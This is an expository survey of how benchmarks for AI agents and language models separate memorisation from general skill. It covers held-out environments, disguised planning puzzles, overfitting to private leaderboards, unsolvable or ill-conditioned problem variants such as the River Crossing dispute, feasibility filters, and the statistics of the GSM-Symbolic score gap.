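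| AppWorld | 168 tasks | 417 tasks that need unseen apps | Writing code to call the apps |

In the list of seven splits, ALFWorld's known rooms count as new draws and its new rooms as new layouts for familiar task types. ScienceWorld adds new values for the most important object in a task, such as the substance to melt. Mind2Web and AppWorld also hold out environments. The sizes of AppWorld's four sets (105 training, 60 development, and 168 and 417 test tasks) are all multiples of three, which is consistent with keeping the three tasks from each scenario together. If they were kept together, even the closer test set would consist of unseen templates.

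The 2023 Mind2Web results suggest that models had trouble with new websites, but no additional trouble when the subject domain was also new. The best model, which had been trained on the benchmark's training set, got 52.0% of steps right on known websites, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% on new websites in new domains. *Mind2Web* attributes the drop to differences in how sites look and work.

The fall could also mean that the tasks on new websites were harder. An agent never trained on any of the data can help test this, because all three test sets are equally new to it. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes such an agent, which performed about equally well on all three. GPT-3.5, with only three worked examples in its prompt, scored 17.4%, 16.2% and 18.6%. GPT-4's scores did decline, from 36.2% to 30.1% and 26.4%, but on only 50 tasks per set. Overall, this evidence favours unfamiliarity as the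 main cause.

A random split can also leave near-duplicates on both sides. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared the wording of Mind2Web's training tasks with that of its test tasks on known websites, using Jaccard similarity (the number of distinct words two tasks share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined). It found pairs of highly similar tasks, so it rebuilt the test set from the tasks that least resembled any other task on the same website.

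ALFWorld's held-out set isn't always harder. In *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini without any memory of past attempts completed 28.6% of tasks in known rooms and 35.7% in new ones. Qwen3-32B scored 79.7% in both. A small gap between known and new rooms is therefore weak evidence that an agent generalises, unless it is compared with the gap for the same model without the added component.

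The split can still detect memory that fits only particular rooms. Liao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B two kinds of memory: detailed records from specific environments, and general procedures that a program had distilled from several agents' records. In new rooms, the agent scored 89.6% with the records alone, 97.1% with the procedures alone and 97.9% with both. Testing only in known rooms would have shown little of this difference, because the detailed records worked well there.

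### Practice since 2024

None of the work described here repeats the count of 17 benchmarks, but benchmarks for phone agents give some indication of whether practice has improved. Tran, Koh and colleagues wrote in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (September 2026) that most of these benchmarks still test each task in only one app. An agent with a high score may therefore understand the task or may only know that app.

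Tran and colleagues built AnyAppBench, an extension of AndroidWorld that changes the app but keeps the instruction, parameter values and success condition the same. For instance, the agent must set an alarm for 6:00 PM in several different clock apps. The benchmark has 100 templates and 52 apps, 11 of them from AndroidWorld. The researchers kept a task-app pair only if a person could complete the task using the agent's six basic actions, such as tapping and typing.

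Eleven agents that received only the instruction completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Tran and colleagues conclude that a high AndroidWorld score doesn't show that an agent has learned the task. Averaged over all 13 agents, the drop was 13.3 points for templates taken from AndroidWorld and 13.8 points for templates written for the new benchmark, so memorised procedures for AndroidWorld's own tasks can't be the main reason for it. The agents may know the original apps better, or those apps may be easier to use. The standard deviation of a single agent's success rate across the new apps was typically 20 to 37 points, so the choice of the 11 original apps could account for part of the difference.

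A further experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in the interface. Tran and colleagues gave five agents a list of steps that would apply in any app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. The agents still had to find the right controls, so knowing the steps was evidently not enough. This is consistent with the Mind2Web result from three years earlier.

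AppWorld is a better example of practice, since it has included a test with unseen apps from the start, and researchers still use that test. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) reports full results on both test sets. It uses the development tasks as well as the training tasks for training, 147 in total. This is legitimate, but it leaves no separate set for choosing between versions of the agent unless the researchers set some of those tasks aside.

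### Altered and disguised rules

All the held-out cases so far follow familiar rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 kinds of task while trying to keep the solution method the same. They describe a task as a function *f_w* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under the conditions *w* of some "world". They kept the task and changed *w*, whereas most tests change *x*.

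In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, each column carries at nine, so 7 + 5 gives 3 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 63. A model that answers 62 has applied the usual base-10 rule despite the instruction. Other tasks with altered rules swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, or numbered list items in the programming language Python from 1 instead of 0.

A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question that depends on the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). If a model passes this check but fails the full task, it is less likely that the model misunderstood the rule.

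GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually did better than chance under the altered rules but much worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. These models are from 2023, so their scores are dated, but the pattern of errors is still useful. All of the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this, because base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 needs only one. The pattern suggests that the models depended on having seen the rule in use.

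Wu and colleagues point out that their comparison can overstate or understate how much a model relies on familiarity. It can overstate this when the altered task is harder in itself. For example, to name a note of a melody in an unusual key, a musician may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. It can understate this when the altered rule is less novel than it looks, as with base-8 arithmetic, which is plentiful on the web. Wu and colleagues also found that models with better scores under normal rules tended to do better under altered ones, so ordinary benchmark scores still carried some information about the more general skill.

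Disguising a puzzle avoids the problem of unequal rules because it changes only the names. In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, an agent rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The obfuscated version replaces terms such as "stack" and "block" with meaningless or misleading words. The rules and solutions stay the same, and a conventional planning program, which ignores the meaning of names, does equally well on both versions.

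Early language models failed almost completely on such disguised puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test with newer models. They generated 360 new problems from eight planning domains, including 45 from Blocksworld, replaced every name with a random string, and checked each plan with a program. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

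| System | All problems, normal names | All problems, disguised | Blocksworld, normal names | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

The disguise still lowered every language model's total, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems out of 245. Some of that drop may have come from the model running out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), since its reasoning was much longer on disguised problems and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

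A model can also recognise a disguised puzzle from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains this way, including Blocksworld, and might have recalled strategies for them. But it lost 7 of 104 problems in the domains it recognised and 7 of 141 in the domains it didn't. If its success had depended on recognition, most of the losses should have been in the unrecognised domains.

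Models have also nearly solved the older disguised problems in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks involve at most five blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without planning software, averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised. Because PlanBench has been public for years, this result is weaker evidence of a general method than success on Corrêa and colleagues' new problems.

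### How repeated scoring wears out a private set

Keeping a test set secret protects it less as more scores are published, because each score reveals a little about it. Suppose 100 developers submit agents that each have a 50% chance of solving each task. On a private set of 100 tasks, their scores will average 50%, but the best will be about 62% by luck alone. With 10,000 submissions, the best will be about 69%. On fresh tasks, the winner would score about 50%. Real submissions resemble one another and real tasks vary in difficulty, so luck would usually add less than this, but the best score would still be too high.

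Feedback makes the problem worse, because a developer who sees the score after each submission can keep only the changes that raise it. After enough rounds, the agent will fit those particular tasks even though the developer has never seen them.

A milder version occurs within a single study. Shridhar and colleagues trained their ALFWorld text agent from eight random starting points and reported the best result for known rooms (40%) and the best for new rooms (35%). Because they selected and measured the agent on the same evaluation tasks, both scores are probably somewhat higher than it would get on fresh tasks.

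The best-documented case of heavy reuse is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's 100 private tasks had not changed since 2019. Four competitions had used them for their leaderboards and given participants about 10,000 scores. The paper calls this a significant risk of overfitting but doesn't measure how much it raised the scores.

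Chollet and colleagues propose two larger hidden sets, one for the running leaderboard and another for the final result. Developers could still overfit to the leaderboard set, but Chollet and colleagues say the split eliminates that risk for the final set. This holds only if developers don't use final results to guide their next entries, so organisers who run a competition every year would eventually need new tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark built from games, also has private sets.

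Organisers can look for overfitting by comparing scores on public and hidden tasks. For entries that used commercial models, ARC Prize treated a score as overfitted if the two differed by more than ten percentage points. One entry exceeded that limit, scoring 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the hidden ones. However, Chollet and colleagues suspected that ARC-AGI-1's sets were not equally hard for people, so part of the difference may be due to the hidden tasks being harder.

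## Parameter changes that make a problem unsolvable, trivial or numerically unstable

A score gap between the original problems and their variants can indicate memorisation only if the variants are fair problems with correct stored answers. Changing a parameter can leave a problem with no solution, an obvious solution, or a solution so sensitive to small errors that a correct method fails the check. The score then changes for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

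### Well-posed problems and degenerate instances

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes continuously with the data, a definition that goes back to Jacques Hadamard. A benchmark instance must also require the method that its template was written to test. An instance is degenerate if its parameters remove the intended problem.

Even a simple template such as "find the larger real root of *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" has several kinds of degenerate instance. If the source problem has *a* = 1, *b* = −5 and *c* = 6, the roots are 2 and 3, so the answer is 3.

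| *a* | *b* | *c* | Result | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 4 | Roots 1 and 4 | A valid variant |
| 1 | −5 | 7 | No real roots | No number is correct |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Every number is a solution | There is no single answer to check |
| 0 | −5 | 6 | The squared term vanishes, and *x* = 1.2 | An easier problem of a different kind |
| 1 | −4 | 4 | Both roots are 2 | Neither root is larger |
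| 2 | −5 | −3 | Roots −0.5 and 3 | The old answer is still correct |

Setting *a* = 0 can also prevent a program from computing the answer key. The quadratic formula divides by 2*a*, so a program that applies it without checking for zero fails, even though the equation has a solution.

Coinciding roots matter more in differential equations. The general solution of *y*″ − 5*y*′ + 6*y* = 0 combines the functions *e*^(2*t*) and *e*^(3*t*), whose exponents come from the roots 2 and 3. When both roots are 2, the second function becomes *t*·*e*^(2*t*), and an agent that follows the usual pattern misses it. Such an instance is legitimate, but it tests whether the agent knows a special case, so the author should include it only on purpose.

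A trivial instance can reveal memorisation, because a memorised procedure may give the wrong answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a puzzle in which four people with supplies must cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. Raising the limit to 300 kg lets everyone cross at once, since the total load is 290 kg. Claude 3.5, an older model, calculated the total and noted that it was within the limit, but still proposed five trips, which is a good sign of recall. However, trivial instances don't belong in an ordinary comparison of scores on original and changed problems, because a model without memorised answers would find them easier than the originals, which could hide a real drop elsewhere.

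### Variants that keep the old answer

The problem in the last row of the table is valid, but it can't expose recall because its answer hasn't changed, as with the notebook problem whose answer was still 8. If a share *q* of the variants keep the old answer, a system that only repeats remembered answers will score 100% on the originals and *q* on the variants. The gap between its scores will be 1 − *q* instead of 1. For questions with a yes or no answer, *q* can easily be a half.

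When some variants keep the original answer, the drop in score also understates memorisation in a system that recalls only some answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems and has memorised the answers to the other 40%, so it scores 100% on the originals. If a fifth of the variants keep the original answer, it scores 60% + 40% × 20% = 68% on the variants. The gap is 32 points, although the model has memorised 40% of the answers.

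Authors can discard variants whose answer is unchanged, but scoring them separately is more informative. In this example, the model would score 100% on those variants and 60% on the rest. If both groups are equally hard, a model that solves every problem from scratch should score about the same on each.

### Small changes in the data, large changes in the answer

A problem can be well-posed and still be a poor test, because continuity sets no limit on how fast the answer changes. Take two equations with a parameter ε:

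*x* + *y* = *b*₁
*x* + (1 + ε)*y* = *b*₂

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *y* = (*b*₂ − *b*₁)/ε, and then *x* = *b*₁ − *y*. On a graph, the equations are two lines that cross at the solution. As ε shrinks, the lines become nearly parallel, so a tiny shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. At ε = 0, the lines coincide if *b*₁ = *b*₂, giving infinitely many solutions. Otherwise they are parallel and never meet, so there is no solution.

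The condition number measures this sensitivity. For a matrix *A*, it is

κ(*A*) = ‖*A*‖ · ‖*A*⁻¹‖

where ‖*A*‖ is the largest factor by which *A* can stretch a vector. If the right-hand sides have a small relative error, the relative error in the solution can be up to κ times as large. For the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1 + ε]], κ is about 7 at ε = 1, about 42 at ε = 0.1 and about 4,000 at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0 the matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. A problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned.

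Rounding the numbers in the question can make a grader reject a correct solution. Suppose a generator sets ε = 0.001, picks the solution *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 1.4, and calculates *b*₁ = 2 and *b*₂ = 2.0014 from it. It stores the solution as the answer key but prints three decimals, so the agent sees *b*₂ = 2.001. The agent solves the printed equations exactly and gets *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. The grader allows an error of 1%, but *x* is off by 67% and *y* by 29%, so the agent fails.

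At ε = 1, the same rounding error of 0.0004 would shift *x* and *y* by only 0.0004 each, and the agent would pass. A researcher who redrew ε would see the score fall and might blame memorisation. Computing the answer key from the numbers as printed would prevent this.

A benchmark can also test ill-conditioning deliberately. In *Re4*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2025) asked a scientific-computing agent for a linear-system solver that works across different sizes of the Hilbert matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1/(*i* + *j* − 1). The matrix's condition number is about 500,000 with five rows and about 10¹³ with ten. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so with ten rows a standard method may leave only three correct. They cite earlier tests in which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 generated possible strategies for this problem but didn't carry them out. In a test like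 this, a drop in score as the matrix grows reflects the agent's numerical skill.

### Stiff equations

A common way of solving a problem can be unstable even when the problem itself isn't sensitive. A differential equation is stiff if part of its solution changes much faster than the behaviour of interest, which forces some solvers to take extremely small steps.

The solution of *dy*/*dt* = −20,000*y* falls almost immediately to zero. The simplest explicit solver computes each value directly from the last one, and a step of length *h* multiplies *y* by 1 − 20,000*h*. With *h* = 0.001 that factor is −19, so the computed value flips sign and grows 19-fold at every step. The solver is stable only for steps shorter than 0.0001. With the same step of 0.001, an implicit solver, which solves an equation for the next value, divides *y* by 1 + 20,000*h* = 21, so the computed value shrinks toward zero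 like the true solution.

Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SciML Agents*, tested whether language models choose the right kind of solver or merely react to large numbers. One of their equations is

*dy*/*dt* = (20,000(sin²*t* + cos²*t*) − 20,000)*y* + cos *t*

The equation reduces to *dy*/*dt* = cos *t*, because sin²*t* + cos²*t* is always 1, which makes the coefficient of *y* zero. An explicit solver is therefore the right choice, even though the equation looks stiff. On a similar equation, GPT-4.1 chose an implicit solver, citing a coefficient of 50,000, but did not account for the fact that the terms multiplied by it cancel.

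With a basic prompt, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 21.7% of the trigonometric cases. When prompted to simplify the coefficients first, it chose correctly in all of them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 100% with either prompt when its reasoning mode was on.

These scores are hard to interpret because "explicit solver" is the right answer to every question in the set. In the terms used above, *q* = 1, so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%. The better prompt may have led GPT-4.1 to simplify the equations, or it may have made the model less likely to choose an implicit solver. Some of the published reasoning does show correct simplification.

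Replacing the second 20,000 with a parameter *K* would fix this. At *K* = 20,000 the coefficient is zero, as before. At *K* = 40,000 it is −20,000 and the equation really is stiff, so the right answer changes. But the author would have to restrict the range of *K*, because at *K* = 0 the coefficient is +20,000, and a solution that starts at 1 exceeds the largest number standard computer arithmetic can hold before *t* reaches 0.04.

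### Parameters that the data cannot identify

In some scientific tasks, the agent sees measurements and has to recover the equation behind them. A parameter in that equation is unidentifiable if different values would produce the same data. For instance, if a metal rod has the same temperature everywhere, no heat flows, so the agent cannot determine the rod's conductivity from the measurements and can only guess.

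More often, the data contain only a little information about a parameter. In *FoundPDE*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify the partial differential equation behind simulated data. These equations describe quantities that vary in both space and time. In one case the model gave a coefficient of 0.000169 when the true value was 0.0000117. The coefficient was 14 times the true value, yet the solution it produced differed from the true one by only 0.05%.

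Small errors in the coefficients can also produce a large error in the solution. For an equation describing how a quantity drifts and spreads, the model's two coefficients were within 5% and 9% of the true values, but the solution was off by 24.7%. A small error in the drift speed moves the predicted pattern further from its true position over time.

Whether an answer passes can therefore depend on what the grader compares. A 10% tolerance on coefficients would reject the first answer and accept the second, while a 10% tolerance on solutions would do the opposite. Liu and colleagues separately report whether the model named the right type of equation, how accurate its coefficients were, and how closely the resulting solution matched.

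A benchmark author can test for weak identifiability in advance by changing one coefficient, say by 10%, and simulating the data again. If the data change by less than the measurement noise, the author shouldn't grade agents' estimates of that coefficient. A different starting state may make the coefficient easier to estimate, as it would if the rod started with one end hot.

### The River Crossing dispute

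The best-known case of unsolvable instances comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave reasoning models four puzzles, gradually made each one larger, ran every instance 25 times and checked the moves with a simulator. Accuracy eventually fell to zero on all four puzzles, and they concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills for planning.

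In one of these puzzles, River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* talent agents must cross a river in a boat with *k* seats. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The number of seats limits how many pairs can cross (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*).

| Seats in the boat | Most pairs that can cross |
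|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 or more | Any number |

Shojaee and colleagues used two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for anything larger. This made every instance with six or more pairs unsolvable, so the simulator marked all answers to those instances as failures.

This limit was already known. In 1998 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, published a list of variations on the related missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which *LLM+AL* (2025) reproduces. In one variation, five pairs can cross in a three-seat boat, but six cannot. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves such limits. For four pairs and two seats, it lists all 26 permitted positions and shows that no series of moves leads from the start to the finish. These impossibility results also apply to the actors puzzle, because its rule is stricter.

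Checking the instances by computer would also have been quick. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible positions for *N* pairs, including unsafe ones, as 2^(2*N*+1). For six pairs that is 8,192, which a program can search almost instantly.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out the error within days and recommended checking that puzzles are solvable before testing models on them. Lawsen also wrote that models had received zeros for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but cited no outputs in which a model recognised this.

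Shojaee and colleagues then removed the instances with six or more pairs. They explained that the puzzle changes considerably at that size because it needs a four-seat boat. They kept their conclusion because most of their models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances and running each one ten times. The model had little trouble with two-seat puzzles, so it didn't show the early failure that Apple's researchers had stressed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. It struggled with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat, just before the puzzle becomes unsolvable. At one point, the paper's discussion wrongly treats puzzles with more than five pairs and three seats as solvable.

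The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle takes hardly any planning with four seats. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. Apple's researchers therefore had a point when they said that a larger boat changes the puzzle, since the extra seat makes the impossible instances easy as well as solvable.

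Apple's claim held up better on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Every instance is solvable, and *N* disks take at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. The models Apple tested began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Lawsen suggested that they were cutting long answers short, and found in a few trials that models could write a correct program for 15 disks. But eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, well under the roughly 64,000 the models could use. The models also made their first mistake early, at around move 40 or 50. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still failed consistently from about eight disks.

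These results suggest that reasoning models of early 2025 had learned the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't reliably carry it out by hand over hundreds of moves. The River Crossing results support a much weaker claim than the original paper made. Newer models may do better on both puzzles.

### Checking instances before the test

The simplest safeguard is a precondition, a constraint on the parameters like the one in the notebook template. For a three-seat boat, it would be *N* ≤ 5. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which extends Apple's puzzle generator, worked out these limits first and added four-seat boats for up to ten pairs.

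*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses preconditions to produce both answerable and unanswerable questions. After an agent plays a game, a program generates questions about what happened. "At which step did you first collect diamond?" has an answer only if the agent collected one. The program normally checks this precondition against the game's records, but for some questions it deliberately breaks the precondition, and the agent should recognise that there is no answer.

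Unanswerable questions need a separate score, since an agent that always declined to answer would get all of them right. GPT-5.1 with the memory system Mem0 scored 92.1% on unanswerable questions but only 8.7% on questions that required combining several facts. With the game history in its prompt and no memory system, it scored 46.9% and 35.7% respectively. Li and colleagues therefore also report a measure that combines how often the agent's attempted answers are right with how many answerable questions it gets right.

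Authors can also limit the range of a parameter. Liu and colleagues tested FoundPDE on coefficients outside its training ranges, but for two types of equation they capped the transport coefficient *k* at 180 times the viscosity ε to keep the simulation stable. Transport can steepen a wave and viscosity smooths it, so if the ratio is too high, the wave forms fronts that are too sharp for the simulation.

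At the usual viscosity of 0.01, this limit caps *k* at 1.8, but the training range already went up to 1.9. Any larger *k* therefore needed more viscosity, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Liu and colleagues also left out the porous-medium equation, *u_t* = (*u*^*m*)*_xx*, because changing the exponent *m* changes the equation's form. At *m* = 1, for example, it becomes the ordinary heat equation.

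Across the 19 types that remained, the model named the right type in 90.5% of cases, compared with 97.3% inside the training ranges. However, an answer can name the right type and still be wrong. For waves travelling in one direction, the model named the right type in 99.6% of cases, but when the velocity was negative and outside the training range, every readable answer had the wave going the wrong way.

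When no simple rule separates good instances from bad ones, authors can solve each instance with two independent methods and compare the results. Gaonkar and colleagues did this for ODE-1000, a set of 1,000 differential-equation problems written by GPT-4.1. For each problem, the model supplied a description in words, a formal equation and a program that solves the equation numerically. The researchers used a mathematics package to derive an exact solution from the equation, and rejected the problem if the exact and numerical solutions differed by more than 1%.

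The two methods are not fully independent, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the formal equation and the program from its own description. If both contained the same misinterpretation of that description, the solutions would agree and the problem would pass. When the solutions differ, the paper attributes the rejection to numerical instability, but the cause may be a mistake in the program.

Many equations have no exact solution, so authors have to compute a reference solution numerically. They can check it by halving the step size until the answer settles. For example, with *dy*/*dt* = −*y* and *y* = 1 at *t* = 0, the simplest explicit solver gives 0.3487 at *t* = 1 with steps of 0.1, and 0.3585 with steps of 0.05. These results differ by 2.7%, so neither is good enough for a grader with a 1% tolerance. Steps of 0.01 and 0.005 give 0.3660 and 0.3670, which differ by about 0.25%, and the true value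 is 0.3679. This check catches errors caused by the step size, but it doesn't detect whether the author has solved the wrong equation.

The grader's tolerance should also reflect the condition number, κ. If the data have a known relative error, a correct method may produce an error up to κ times as large, so a stricter tolerance could reject correct work. In the example with ε = 0.001, rounding changed the right-hand sides by about 0.014%, and κ was about 4,000, so the tolerance would have to be about 57%. That is too wide for a useful test, so the author should print more digits or discard the instance.

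Alternatively, the grader can substitute the agent's answer into the printed equations. The agent's answer of *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 would rightly pass. However, this check is lenient on ill-conditioned problems, because very different answers can also fit closely. Here, *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 1.4 fit the printed equations to within 0.0004.

### What a feasibility filter costs

A rule that discards instances judged unsolvable or unreliable is a feasibility filter, and the instances that pass it are the filtered draw. The agent's score describes only the filtered draw. Let *r* be the share of instances kept, *s* the agent's score on them and *u* its unknown score on the rest. Its score over the full range is

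*rs* + (1 − *r*)*u*

Suppose the filter keeps 60% of the draws and the agent solves 90% of those, or 54% of all draws. Its score over the full range would be 54% if it failed all the discarded draws and 94% if it solved them all. The uncertainty always equals the share discarded, here 40 percentage points, however many instances the agent attempts.

Authors can narrow this range by publishing how many draws they rejected and why. Suppose that of every 100 draws, 30 have no solution and the filter rejected another 10 only because a solver failed on them. That leaves 70 fair problems, including those 10. The agent solved 54 of the 70 and might have solved up to 10 more if the filter had kept them, so its score on the fair problems is between 77% and 91%.

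Filtering can also distort the score gap between originals and variants. If benchmark developers filter only the variants, they may remove the hardest ones and hide a real drop, so they should apply the same filter to both sets. Even then, the remaining variants may be valid but harder than the originals, and feasibility filters are not designed to detect that.

A grader can introduce a similar filter by leaving out some of the agent's answers. Gaonkar and colleagues report accuracy on ODE-1000 only for programs that ran without crashing. By this measure, extra training raised the small model Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 63% to 88%. But only 27% of its programs ran before the training, compared with 97% afterwards. If crashes count as failures, its accuracy rose much more, from 17% to 85%.

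### When the filter is itself a solver

Proving that an instance has no solution can be difficult, so benchmark designers often run a solver and discard the instances it can't solve. This removes solvable instances that are too hard for that solver along with the impossible ones, and it favours agents that work like the solver.

Suppose a standard explicit solver handles 60 of 100 solvable equations, and a benchmark keeps only those 60. An agent that always calls this solver with the same settings scores 100%. So does an agent that chooses its method to suit each equation and can solve 95 of the original 100, including all 60 in the benchmark. The benchmark scores don't distinguish the two agents, although they would score 60% and 95% on the full set.

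Filtering biases the problems in ODE-1000. Each problem had to have an exact solution that the mathematics package could find, which excludes many nonlinear equations. GPT-4.1's own program also had to solve it to within 1%, so the set probably favours the methods that GPT-4.1 tends to choose. GSM-Agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to select its problems, so it may favour similar models. RSI-PDEbench also filters its equations, so its scores apply only to the equations that passed the filter.

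Authors can reduce the bias by using a much stronger solver than the agents are likely to use, or by keeping an instance if any of several different solvers finds a solution that passes a separate check. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a simulator can check a river-crossing plan move by move. Authors can put instances that no solver handles and nobody has proved impossible in a separate "unresolved" group, so that a later agent can still get credit for solving one.

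## Measuring the score gap in mathematics tests, and its rival explanations

Valid variants of a question can be harder than the original, so a model may score lower on them without having memorised anything. The best-known dispute about this concerns GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates built from school mathematics questions. Language models answer these questions one at a time and without tools, but the same arguments about the score gap apply to agents.

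### How recall and difficulty can produce the same gap

Suppose a model solves a share *r* of the original problems with a method that also works for new values. Of the problems it can't solve this way, it has memorised the answers to a share *m*. Its score on the originals is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*. On the variants, the memorised answers are wrong. If the variants are also harder, the model fails a share *d* of those it would otherwise have solved, so it scores *r*(1 − *d*). Subtracting the second score from the first gives

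gap = (1 − *r*)*m* + *rd*

The first term comes from recall and the second from difficulty. A test yields only two scores, which can't determine three unknowns. A model that scores 90% on the originals and 82% on the variants fits every row of this table:

| Explanation | *r* | *m* | *d* | Part of the gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder variants only | 90% | 0% | 8.9% | 0 points |
| Some of each | 86% | 28.6% | 4.7% | 4 points |
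| Recall only | 82% | 44.4% | 0% | 8 points |

In the first row, the model has memorised nothing. In the last, it has memorised nearly half of the problems that it can't solve.

A third measurement can separate the two explanations. Suppose a control model that has never seen the originals scores 75% on them and 72% on the variants. It has lost 4% of what it could solve, so *d* = 4%. If the same *d* applies to the first model, then *r* = 82% / 0.96 = 85.4%. Recall then accounts for 4.6 points of the gap and difficulty for the other 3.4. The assumption of a shared *d* is weak, because a model that is worse at multiplication will lose more when the numbers grow. A better comparison would use two copies of one model, with only one trained on the originals.

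The equation also shows why a small gap is weak evidence against memorisation. If a model can solve 98% of the originals by a sound method, recall can add at most two percentage points, even if it has memorised every answer. If the variants are easier than the originals, *d* is negative and can cancel the effect of recall.

### GSM-Symbolic and its conclusion

In October 2024, a team at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates and generated 50 variants from each, 5,000 in all. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and the model wrote out its steps before answering.

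Of the 25 models tested, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. The strongest models changed much less. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data. They also proposed a broader hypothesis, that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

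Some variants changed only the names in the problems, and others changed only the numbers. Scores stayed close to the original level when the names changed and fell further when the numbers did. Recall would produce this pattern, because a remembered answer is still correct after a change of name. Trouble with arithmetic would produce it too, because new names don't make a calculation any harder, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of recall (*m*) from that of difficulty (*d*).

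### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent observations

Fifty variants of one template all need the same method, so a model that solves one will probably solve most of the others. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the 25 models and measured how consistent they were. For 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model in the rerun, got the original and all 50 variants right or got them all wrong.

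The spread of the scores shows how much information is lost. The 5,000 variants form 50 sets, each with one variant from each of the 100 templates. Gemma-2-27b-it solved 87.6% of the variants. If every answer had independently had an 87.6% chance of being correct, its scores on the sets would have had a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.876 × 0.124) = 3.30 points. The actual standard deviation was 1.92 points, because every set contains the same mix of easy and hard templates.

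From these two figures we can estimate ρ, the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template:

ρ = 1 − 1.92² / 3.30² ≈ 0.66

With *k* variants per template, the variance of the average score is 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers to variants of the same template. For *k* = 50 and ρ ≈ 0.65, this factor is about 33, so the model's 5,000 answers estimate its score on new templates about as precisely as 150 independent answers would.

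The 100 originals limit precision even more, because each gives only one result. Suppose a model always solves the original and all the variants for 60 templates. For the other 40, it solves 30 of the originals and 55% of each template's variants. It then scores 90% on the originals and 60 + 40 × 0.55 = 82% on the variants, as in the earlier example.

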